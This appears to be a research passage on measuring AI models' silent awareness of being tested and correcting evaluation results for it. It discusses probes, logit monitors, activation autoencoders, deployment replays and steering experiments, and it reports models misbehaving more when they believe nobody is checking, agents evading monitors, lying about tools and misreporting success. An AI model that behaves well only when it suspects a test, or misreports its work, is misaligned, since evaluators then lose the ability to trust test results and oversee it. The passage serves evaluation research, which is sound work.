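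A team at UK AISI used one of these models, built on Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B, to measure how often a model acts on evaluation awareness without mentioning it. The team told the model in the prompt whether it was in an evaluation or in deployment. It used type hints about 70% of the time in evaluations and 12% in deployment. When it reasoned before answering, it mentioned the evaluation in nearly all the runs that accounted for this gap, so testers could usually detect the awareness by reading the reasoning. When the team told it to answer without reasoning, it hardly ever mentioned evaluations but still used type hints about 25% of the time in evaluations, compared with 11% in deployment.

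The team then took answers in which the model had mentioned the evaluation and regenerated them, up to 20 times, until the mention disappeared. If the awareness had disappeared too, type hints should have fallen to about 10%, but they remained in about half of the new answers. The team suspects that some of the awareness survived in a disguised form, such as reasoning about professional coding standards. The results were fragile, however, because most other wordings of the prompts produced much less awareness of any kind.

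Montoya, Haskins and Adams ran a similar experiment on two coding models in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They regenerated the reasoning of a Nemotron model until they could detect no mention of evaluations, and the model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests than in deployment. In a smaller model from the Qwen3.5 family, the remaining gap was 65.3 points.

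A tester who sorted these runs by what the model wrote would put them all in the low-credence group, even though the code shows that the model was treating the situation as a test. The tester also couldn't apply a standard correction for silent awareness, because the gap was nine times as large in one model as in the other.

The gap may not reflect a belief about the model's situation, because training may have linked type hints directly to certain words in the prompt. Ordinary models also lack this built-in sign, so the method shows that silent awareness is possible but does not give testers a way to measure it in the model they are about to release.

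### Reading output probabilities

A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, then converts these scores into probabilities. A logit monitor uses them to estimate how close the model is to voicing suspicion that it is being tested, even if it never does.

At the end of each sentence of a model's reasoning, the monitor computes the probability that the model would write "The user might be testing" next. It does this by multiplying the model's probabilities for the successive tokens. The tests covered two open models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3 32B, and used safety prompts from FORTRESS and real conversations from WildChat, a public collection.

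They reported the results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With a single run per prompt, the monitor reached 0.79 on Kimi K2.5. Counting the runs in which the model voiced suspicion gave only 0.75, even with 100 runs per prompt. The monitor scored 0.74 before the model had written any reasoning. It also beat the count on Qwen 3 32B.

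For the correction, the most useful finding may be how little the score depended on whether the model spoke up. Whether a particular run contained a statement of suspicion explained 0.4% of the variation in scores. Whether its prompt had produced such a statement in any of 100 runs explained 24.9%. This suggests that a prompt makes the model suspicious to some degree, and that chance largely decides whether it says so in a given run. If that is right, a tester who sorts runs by what the model wrote will often put equally suspicious runs in different groups. (It is also possible that the monitor misses real differences between runs of the same prompt.)

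The monitor outputs a true probability, but it is the probability that the model will write a particular sentence, not the model's credence that it is being tested. A model could be certain that it is being tested and still be very unlikely to use those exact words. Only 13.3% of the statements that a judge flagged in Kimi's reasoning began with the chosen phrase. Scores for the original sentence had a correlation of 0.59 with scores for "This is clearly a test" and only 0.08 with scores for "This is a fictional scenario".

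Other researchers tried to avoid relying on the model's usual wording. They trained GPT-4.1 to associate one arbitrary word with deployment and another with evaluation, then compared the probabilities of the two words at the start of an answer. This comparison classified about 65% of prompts correctly. They dropped the project, partly because the training may change the model under study.

### Linear probes

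A model represents each token it processes as a list of numbers called an activation. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers. Researchers choose the weights so that the sum is high for one set of examples and low for another.

Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes to separate test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes also worked on real-world test and deployment prompts, which suggests that the model represents the distinction internally. Montoya and colleagues trained probes on examples unrelated to coding and applied them to the coding runs from which they had removed every mention of evaluations. The AUC was 0.81 for the Nemotron model and 0.71 for the Qwen model.

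A probe can only learn what distinguishes its training examples, and researchers pick those examples by what the prompt says or where it came from. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic contrasted prompts that explicitly described a test with prompts that described the same situation without calling it a test. Such a probe might respond to the topic of testing, so a user who asks for help writing an exam could produce a high score even when the model has no doubt the user is real. Anthropic called its probe somewhat noisy and found that it agreed only weakly with another method, in which a second model describes the first model's activations in words.

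### Turning activations into text

That method uses a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to more accurate reconstructions. In the versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

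The descriptions often contain false details. For example, a description of a passage about Korean history might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. General themes, such as "this is a safety evaluation", are more reliable, especially when they recur over several tokens.

To measure awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a grader read the description of each. They counted a transcript as aware if the grader saw awareness in any of the 50. On 186 descriptions that two of the researchers graded by hand, the grader agreed with them 97% of the time. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model had never mentioned being tested.

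The method also missed awareness that the model expressed in its response. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the autoencoder found awareness less often than the judge did by reading the text. This is probably because the model's remarks about testing took up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, and the 50 random tokens usually came from other parts.

The rule that one token is enough to flag a transcript strongly affects the results. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, sampling 10 tokens would flag about 10% of transcripts and sampling 50 would flag 39%. The researchers call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the scores only to compare evaluations or conditions.

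Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview raise a similar problem about what to count. Anthropic ran automated audits with simulated users, discarded the transcripts in which the scenario or system prompt had mentioned evaluation or monitoring, and read the activations at the start of each of the model's turns. It found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of turns and ambiguous signs in 9.4%. The remaining 7.6% are the aware turns mentioned earlier. The share of aware turns could be anywhere from 7.6% to 17.0%, depending on how one counts the ambiguous ones.

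Counting whole conversations gives a much higher figure, with unverbalized awareness in 28.7% of the separate conversations within the audits. *Overview*, another online summary of the card, says that in about 29% of transcripts the model privately considered whether it was being tested, and probably means these conversations. Most full investigations, which can contain several conversations, showed some awareness, though Anthropic thinks that closing discussions about the evaluation may partly explain this. In ordinary coding sessions, by comparison, Anthropic found awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns.

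A correction requires an estimate of the model's belief just before it acts. The rate of suspicion per conversation may be too high, because it includes suspicion that arose after the model acted. The rate per turn may be too low if most turns have nothing to do with the temptation in the test.

### Opposite answers about the same task

*Training Natural Schemers* shows how far two methods of measuring test awareness can diverge. The paper uses three tasks in which a user's request conflicts with a company policy. A judge checked the reasoning of the original Kimi K2.6 for suspicion of a test, and the researchers also asked the model Needham and colleagues' five questions about new runs of the same tasks.

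| Task | Runs in which the reasoning raised a test | Average score when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbag | 1 of 144 (0.7%) | 1.00 |
| Typecheck | 31 of 192 (16%) | 1.00 |
| Sales | 30 of 170 (18%) | 1.00 |

If a tester estimated credence from the reasoning in the sandbag task, almost every run would belong in the low-credence group and the raw misbehavior rate would need little correction. Estimating it from the answers instead would leave no low-credence runs, so overlap would fail and no correction would be possible.

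The two methods still give conflicting results when they cover the same runs. After Mitrani Hadida and colleagues trained the model further, a judge found no suspicion in any of 732 runs of the sales task. On samples of those runs, the trained models' average score when asked was 0.69 if the task files indicated monitoring and 0.43 if they did not.

The truth about the sandbag runs probably lies between the two extremes. The original model justified its verdict by citing the policy document, a file about monitoring and a request that seemed designed to conflict with the policy. All three were in its context while it worked, so it could have suspected a test from the beginning, but it could equally have paid them no attention until someone asked.

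### Why the scores are not probabilities of belief

A calibrated measure of test credence would give a score of 0.2 to runs in which the model put the chance of a test at 20%. None of these methods has been shown to do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they have no evidence that their scores are calibrated, so a score of 0.2 can't be assumed to mean a credence of 20%.

Forecasters calibrate their probabilities by comparing them with outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Testers could do the same with any of these scores by checking how many of the runs with a score of 0.3 were really tests. This would calibrate the score to the true share of tests, the s(x) of the previous section, which may be quite different from the model's belief. For example, a model that takes every conversation for a test has a *c*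 near 1 even in real use.

As with the model's own credence, the correction can still work when the score's scale is wrong, as long as testers use the score only to sort runs into groups. But runs with the same score must also have the same mix of beliefs in tests and in deployment, which is harder to achieve, and even a fairly accurate label can fall far short of it.

### What labeling errors do to the corrected rate

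Suppose that in each run the model believes either that the situation is real or that it is a test. It misbehaves in 12% of the runs it believes are real and 1% of the runs it believes are tests. It believes the situation is real in 5% of test runs and 95% of deployment runs. Its rate of misbehavior in deployment is then 0.95 × 12% + 0.05 × 1%, or about 11.5%.

The testers cannot see these beliefs, so they label each run with one of the methods above. They correctly label 80% of the runs in which the model believes the situation real, and they wrongly give the label "real" to 10% of the others. In 20,000 test runs, the expected result is:

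| Label | Model believes "real" | Model believes "test" | All runs | Bad runs | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Real" | 800 | 1,900 | 2,700 | 115 | 4.3% |
| "Test" | 200 | 17,100 | 17,300 | 195 | 1.1% |
| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 | 310 | 1.55% |

Only 800 of the 2,700 runs labeled "real" are labeled correctly. The model suspects a test in 19 runs out of 20, so a small error rate among those runs produces more wrong "real" labels than correct ones. The rate in the "real" group is therefore 4.3% when it should be 12%.

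In deployment, the same method would label 76.5% of runs "real" (80% of the 95% that the model believes are real, plus 10% of the other 5%). The corrected rate is 0.765 × 4.3% + 0.235 × 1.1%, or about 3.5%, which closes only a fifth of the gap between the raw rate of 1.55% and the true rate of 11.5%. Even if the testers knew that the model believes the situation is real in exactly 95% of deployment runs, their estimate would rise only to 4.1%.

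In this example, the transport assumption holds for the model's belief but fails for the label. Runs labeled "real" have a misbehavior rate of 4.3% in tests and 11.9% in deployment, where nearly all of those labels are correct. In general, random labeling errors move the corrected rate towards the raw one, and labels with no information would reproduce the raw rate exactly.

### Recovering the 12% from known error rates

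If the testers know how often they mislabel runs, they can undo the damage. Let *f* be the share of test-believing runs that wrongly get the label "real", and *s* the share of real-believing runs that correctly get it. If N is the unknown number of real-believing runs, then:

s × N + f × (20,000 − N) = 2,700

With *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, N is 700/0.7, or 1,000. The same equation works for the bad runs alone. Replacing 20,000 with 310 and 2,700 with 115 gives 84/0.7, or 120 bad runs in which the model believed the situation was real. Dividing 120 by 1,000 recovers the 12%.

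The remaining 190 bad runs out of 19,000 give the 1%. In deployment, 76.5% of runs are labeled "real", which implies a true share of (0.765 − 0.1)/0.7, or 95%. Combining these figures gives the correct deployment rate of 11.5%.

The division by *s* − *f* cancels when the testers compute the rate for real-believing runs, so that rate depends only on *f*:

rate when the model believes "real" = (115 − 310f) / (2,700 − 20,000f)

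The estimate is very sensitive to *f*. If the testers thought *f* was 8% when it was really 10%, they would estimate 8.2% instead of 12%, and a deployment rate of about 8%. If they thought it was 12%, they would estimate 26%, and a deployment rate of about 25%.

Chance also makes the estimate less reliable when there are fewer runs. In 1,000 test runs, the model would believe the situation is real in about 50, but random variation in the labels alone could make that number appear to be anywhere from about 20 to 80.

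The calculation also assumes that labeling errors are equally common in good and bad runs, which may not be true. A model that misbehaves because it thinks nobody is checking might explain itself less, which would make its belief harder to detect. Suppose that, among runs in which the model believed the situation was real, the testers correctly labeled only 60% of the bad ones and 80% of the good ones. The formula would then return about 9%. The error rates must also be the same in deployment as in tests, even though the prompts, tools and conversation length may differ between the two.

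### Why testers seldom know their error rates

To find the error rates, testers would need runs in which they already knew what the model believed. Donnelly and colleagues explain why the obvious sources don't provide these. Asking the model in a separate exchange doesn't show for certain what it thought in the original one. The prompt's origin doesn't establish what the model believed either, because real users sometimes test a model with jailbreaks, and a model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request.

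To solve this, they built a model that labels its own runs. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are under evaluation. Further training removed discussion of evaluations and of the sign from the model's reasoning. How often the sign appeared generally depended on what the model was told. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers by default, in 94.3% when the system prompt announced an evaluation, and in none when the prompt said this was not an evaluation.

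The researchers used the sign as a label to test ten linear probes, 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens (which translates activations into likely words), and several versions of an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations). They built them all on the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant. Over four sets of prompts, the best probe had a median AUC of 0.66, the best version of the lens 0.72, and the best version of the oracle 0.63.

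The scores behind those medians varied widely between datasets. The best probe reached 0.79 on WildChat but only 0.51 on a benchmark designed to study evaluation awareness. Another probe scored 0.93 on a set of reasoning problems and slightly below chance on WildChat. The 0.93 probably had little to do with awareness, since every prompt in the reasoning set began with one of two words, and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.97.

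These detectors are much worse than the labels in the example. Those labels are right for 80% of the runs in which the model believes the situation is real and wrong for 10% of the other runs, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.93 if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.72 and the same 10% of false labels, testers would correctly label only about 32% of the runs in which the model believes the situation is real. The corrected rate would then be 1.8%, barely above the raw 1.55%.

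Even the section sign is an imperfect record of belief. It tracked exam-like features, such as multiple-choice answers, which the original model also tended to mention, but it did not track suspicion about a user's intentions. On two sets of agentic tasks, in which the model works with tools and may have the chance to do harm, the sign appeared in only 6.3% and 0.4% of answers, even when the model was told outright in the prompt that this was an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar format of those tasks. Many tests of misbehavior use the same format, so even a model trained to label its belief rarely does so there.

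## Production data: how suspicion differs between tests and real use

Even with a perfect measure of *c*, testers would need to know how it is distributed across real users' conversations, and few people outside an AI company can find out. The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's June 2026 study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which looked for signs of suspicion in real conversations, replays of real conversations and ordinary tests.

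### How the replay works

The researchers used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. To simulate the release of a new model, they picked user messages at random from the previous model's traffic and deleted everything after each one. The new model then wrote the next reply in an environment built to resemble the live product.

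A grading model checked each reply for 20 behaviors, from hateful content to lying about tools. The researchers used the share of replies that showed each behavior as the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model was in use, they ran the same grading model on its real traffic to see how accurate the forecasts were.

Each replay covers only one reply, because longer replays did not noticeably improve the estimates in early trials. The figures below describe ordinary chat, because the sample excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and anything from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies build on the models) or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also excludes users who do not let OpenAI use their data.

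### Three measures of awareness, side by side

In the awareness comparison, GPT-5.2 wrote the replies in every setting, and separate calls to GPT-5.2 examined the results. A detector read each transcript in a fresh context and classified it as real traffic or an evaluation. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was being evaluated, and another searched it for metagaming.

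| Setting | Runs | Detector labeled it a test | Verbalized awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | about 300,000 | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 224,000 to 300,000 | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | about 10,000 | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | about 1,000 | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | about 3,000 | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
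| AIME (mathematics) | about 1,000 | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 360 | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | about 810 | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

On every measure, the replays are much closer to real traffic than the alignment tests are. But the rates differ widely between measures. In real traffic, the detector's label is about 300 times as common as a statement of suspicion.

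The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its near-perfect score on tests therefore probably overstates how often GPT-5.2 suspected it was being tested while it worked.

The 26.80% rate for scheming tests is an average over 15 quite different tests. One of them, which gives the model a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation, supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs, and the model voiced awareness of being tested in 43.68% of these. It never did so in eight of the other 14 tests. A different mix of the same tests would have produced a very different distribution of suspicion, and therefore different weights.

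### What the figures imply for overlap

The correction needs test runs at every level of credence that occurs in deployment. Suppose a tester sorted the 10,000 scheming runs by the detector's label and reweighted them to match real traffic. The detector labeled 99.99% of them as tests, which leaves about one run labeled real. That run would have to represent the 94.62% of production traffic with the same label, so its weight would be 0.9462/0.0001, or nearly 9,500.

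The corrected misbehavior rate would be at least 94.6% if the model misbehaved in that run and at most 5.4% if it did not. The run came from a test called Literature QA, so the other 14 scheming tests have no overlap with the bulk of real traffic. More runs would help very slowly, because at a rate of one in 10,000, a tester would need about half a million runs to collect 50 labeled real. Even that rate is based on a single observation, so the true share could be anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800.

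This is arithmetic on a yes-or-no label that a separate call assigned afterwards. It does not use the model's credence during the task, which nobody measured. The other two measures give a completely different picture of the same runs:

| Sign used to sort the runs | Scheming runs without it | Real traffic without it | Weight of a run without it | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's label | 0.01% | 94.62% | 9,462 | 1.1 |
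| Metagaming | 38.13% | 99.88% | 2.6 | about 3,800 |
| Verbalized awareness | 73.20% | 99.98% | 1.4 | about 7,300 |

As with Kimi K2.6 on the sandbag task, the correction looks easy under one measure and is impossible under another. The small weights in the bottom row are not reassuring, because many of the 7,320 silent runs may have involved unstated suspicion.

A finer scale would not necessarily help the detector either. If it answers "test" whenever its credence is above one half, then its credence is above one half for nearly all the tests and below one half for nearly all the real traffic, and measuring that credence more precisely would not change this.

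The gap in voiced suspicion also occurs in agentic work. Hsu and Arnesen compared a test of whether coding agents respect warnings with similar situations in real Codex sessions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the six models they studied voiced awareness in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Whichever test and real rates belong to the same model, a test run without voiced awareness would get a weight between about 1.8 and 5.9. Weights of this size are workable, provided that the absence of voiced awareness means roughly the same thing in both settings.

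### Why the deployment distribution is unknown before release

The distribution of *c* in deployment depends on both the traffic and the model. OpenAI tracked 20 behaviors from model to model, including verbalized awareness, which fell in real traffic from 10.3 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 2.2 with GPT-5.4. (The table above gives a rate of 18 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, presumably because that comparison used a different monitor.) Assuming that GPT-5.4 would voice suspicion as often as GPT-5.2 would have overestimated its rate by a factor of nearly five.

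Suspicion can also rise from one model to the next. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic's automated audits on the share of transcripts in which a model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The share was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The audits are tests, so these figures don't directly measure suspicion in real use, but they are another reason not to borrow the distribution from an older model.

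Traffic also changes over time. OpenAI's researchers tracked misbehavior rates weekly and found that, for the median behavior, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models. The behaviors that changed most varied more between models. This comparison is hard to interpret because the system prompt was updated during the same weeks, and it concerns misbehavior rather than suspicion, but the likely causes would affect both. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, mentions new tools, world events, seasonal shifts and users who adapt to what a new model can do.

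Some real users are themselves testing the model. The researchers found that many of the production conversations the detector had labeled as tests came from people who were informally trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments. A user who pastes in a riddle to see whether the model can solve it is running a casual test, so the model's suspicion is correct, whereas homework only looks like an exam. The share of real use with a high *c* will therefore never be zero, and it may well vary with the school year.

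Agentic use differs from chat, and the differences within agentic use may be larger. OpenAI's work on metagaming reports that reviewers flagged and confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies, and warns that the rates are not comparable between models. In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, however, voiced awareness appeared in 4.6% to 23.5% of the Codex cases. The two sources differ in their measures, their models and how they selected cases. Hsu and Arnesen looked for real situations comparable to their test, in which an agent runs into a warning or restriction. Such an obstacle may look like a test even when it occurs in a real user's project.

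To correct the result of a test about warnings, a tester needs the distribution of *c* in real situations that contain warnings. In the distribution over all traffic, the values of *c* would be far too low. Companies can search their logs for comparable cases, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but the matching is approximate, and the logs may contain few cases of a rare temptation.

Suppose again that a model misbehaves in 12% of the runs it believes are real and 1% of those it believes are tests. If it suspected a test in 4.6% of deployment runs, its misbehavior rate in deployment would be 11.5%, and if it suspected one in 23.5%, the rate would be 9.4%, so the uncertainty is tolerable here. In the scheming example, lowering the share of production labeled real from 94.6% to 80% would reduce the weight of the single test run the model believed was real from about 9,500 to 8,000, while finding one more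 such run would halve it. When overlap is this poor, having too few of these runs is a bigger problem than not knowing the deployment distribution.

### Older traffic and public chats as stand-ins

A company can estimate the deployment distribution by replaying its previous model's traffic with the new model and measuring suspicion in the replies. This accounts for the new model's own tendencies, which the old logs don't show. For GPT-5.4, a replay of GPT-5.2's conversations predicted verbalized awareness in 2.7 per 100,000 replies, close to the real figure of 2.2. But rates this small rest on few cases, since 2.2 per 100,000 is only about 15 in the roughly 700,000 conversations sampled from GPT-5.4's deployment.

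Replays can also arouse less suspicion than real use. When GPT-5.2 replayed its own traffic, it voiced suspicion that it was being tested 0.007% of the time, compared with 0.018% in production. A commenter on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models tend to mention evaluations when something unexpected happens, such as a tool returning an error or a file changing since the model last looked at it. A replay without live tools may have fewer of these surprises, which could explain the difference.

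Outside researchers don't have a company's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users agreed to have their chats published in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the misbehavior rates with those in production. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private traffic. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

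Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models. About 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 of the production rate, which is close enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but hardly enough to decide whether a rate is acceptable. For six categories that the researchers associate with agentic work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, the multiplicative errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. This is probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

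The correction needs the distribution of suspicion in current use, and Sheahan and Carroll's results do not establish that WildChat reproduces it, because none of the 19 categories they checked was evaluation awareness. Outsiders would also struggle to measure that distribution, since companies generally do not show them a model's raw reasoning. Without the reasoning, the average error in Sheahan and Carroll's estimates of misaligned behavior rose only moderately, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but a measure of verbalized awareness would lose most of its evidence.

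Public records of agentic work are beginning to appear. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from the traffic of her organization, Transluce. She found severe cases of agents evading monitors in around 2% of sessions, and severe cases of agents misrepresenting success in a similar share. Such sessions could be replayed to test agentic work, where WildChat is weakest. Someone with access to private logs would first have to check that the replays predict what happens in production, as OpenAI did for WildChat.

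### Matching the sample instead of weighting it

Deployment simulation draws its contexts from real use, so each run can have a weight of 1. For GPT-5.2's replays of its own traffic, weights based on the detector's label would be 0.997 for conversations labeled real and 1.05 for those labeled tests, so there would be almost nothing to correct.

The method also doesn't need an estimate of *c*. If the replayed contexts are the ones the new model will meet, and the replay environment behaves like the live one, the model's beliefs will be the same in replay as in real use, whatever they are. These two conditions replace the transport assumption and, unlike it, can be checked directly after release.

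OpenAI's researchers made that check for three models. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviors are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any forecasts that got their order roughly right would correlate well.

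Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall between models is harder. The researchers compared simulation with the challenging prompts that OpenAI uses in its usual safety reports, which it collects from real conversations that led to bad replies. For disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, because those prompts never drew extremist content from any of the models and so showed no change. When smaller changes are included, simulation's lead shrinks to 20 of 27 against 16 of 27.

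The simplest alternative to simulation is to forecast that each behavior's rate will stay the same. Before looking at GPT-5.4's production results, the researchers registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this forecast, but the data did not support the hypothesis. Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors but no better on average (p = 0.66). It did better for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed a lot, but for only 3 of the other 9.

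Two behaviors largely canceled each other out in the overall score. GPT-5.2 lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. Simulation predicted a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207, so assuming no change would have missed that the rate roughly tripled. For fabricated facts, GPT-5.2's rate was 268, the predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 127 and the actual rate was 322, so assuming no change would have been much more accurate.

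The largest forecasting error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the replay environment and the live product, which they isolated by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for any behavior would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the replies in the replays came from a different sampling system than the one that serves users, and they have since changed it.

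That miss is also a reason for caution about corrections based on suspicion. In the same set of forecasts, the replays came close to GPT-5.4's actual rate of verbalized awareness. A model can voice about as much suspicion in a test as in real use and still behave very differently, because the two environments differ in some way other than hints of testing.

Simulation cannot replace tests of rare and serious misbehavior. OpenAI puts the lowest rate that simulation can measure at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Scheming tests exist to present the model with temptations that ordinary traffic seldom contains.

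The researchers suggest combining the approaches by replaying a disproportionate number of risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. This would use importance weights again, but much more safely, because testers who choose the sampling rates know the weights exactly and don't need to estimate *c*.

### When simulated tools give the test away

Agents are the hardest case because they may call tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on files, websites and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI's researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 of OpenAI employees' Codex sessions.

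To measure realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 discriminator a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. With a basic simulator, the discriminator chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

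This test is more demanding than the one for chat, where the detector merely labeled similar shares of real and replayed conversations as evaluations. But the result shows only that one model could not tell the difference. OpenAI's warning in its December 2026 post that flawed tool responses can give a simulation away therefore still applies. OpenAI also wrote that researchers must keep checking whether simulated results predict behavior in live use.

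Anthropic faces a similar problem from a different starting point. Kumari reports that it now builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. Unlike a plain replay, such a scenario can include a temptation that the original session lacked, but the model may recognize the test from what the testers added.

Reweighting may be more useful for correcting an imperfect simulation than for correcting a traditional test. Suppose that flawed tools make a model suspicious in 30% of replays, but real tools would make it suspicious in only 10%. The unsuspecting replays would get a weight of 1.29 and the suspicious ones 0.33, and the effective sample size would still be 84% of the number of runs. Testers would need to know the 10% figure, perhaps from the previous model's live sessions, and have a way to detect suspicion that the model does not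 voice.

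## Experiments that change what the model believes

A correction that treats belief as the cause of behavior assumes that a model that suspected a test would have behaved differently if it had suspected nothing. Ordinary test results cannot establish this, because whatever makes a model suspicious may also affect its behavior in other ways.

A test set might contain 500 crude temptations to misbehave and 500 subtle ones. The model suspects a test in 80% of the crude runs and 20% of the subtle ones. It misbehaves in 2% of the crude runs and 10% of the subtle ones, whether or not it is suspicious. Over the whole set, it misbehaves in 3.6% of suspicious runs and 8.4% of the others, so suspicion appears to cut misbehavior by more than half even though it has no effect. If users set the same mix of tasks but made the model suspicious only 2% of the time, reweighting would raise the estimate from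 6% to 8.3%, while the true deployment rate would still be 6%.

Correlations in real data can be just as misleading. OpenAI compared a version of o3 from late in capabilities training with the released model. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming (thinking about oversight) almost disappeared and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of runs. In a test that gives the model a reason to underperform on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehavior rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Although the two moved together in both tests, this doesn't show that thinking about oversight encourages misbehavior. Metagaming is broader than suspicion of a test, and training changed much else about o3 between the two versions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of metagaming or of suspicion.

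An experiment can do better by changing the model's belief about whether it is being tested while keeping the task the same. Researchers have tried this by altering a model's activations, written reasoning, prompt and training.

### Suppressing test-related activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an attempt to change the belief by intervening on the model's activations. The researchers first looked for directions in the activations that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into features that people can label. Their labels included "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Four more came from pairs of prompts. For one, the researchers subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from the activation at the end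 of "The following is a fictional scenario".

They then reran three tests of misbehavior while pushing the model's activations the opposite way along one direction at a time, at every token.

| Test | Runs with verbalized awareness, unaltered model | Misbehavior, unaltered model | Highest misbehavior rate under suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
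| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made verbalized awareness less common. For most directions, the model then misbehaved in 1 to 5% of runs or in none. The sabotage result is weak by itself because it rests on at most a few bad runs out of 50. If three bad runs were split at random between two sets of 50, all three would land in the same set about a quarter of the time.

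Suppression never made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave as often as the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, and it did worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots when some directions were suppressed. Anthropic concludes that awareness accounts for part of Sonnet 4.5's good behavior and that training also improved its behavior in ways unrelated to awareness.

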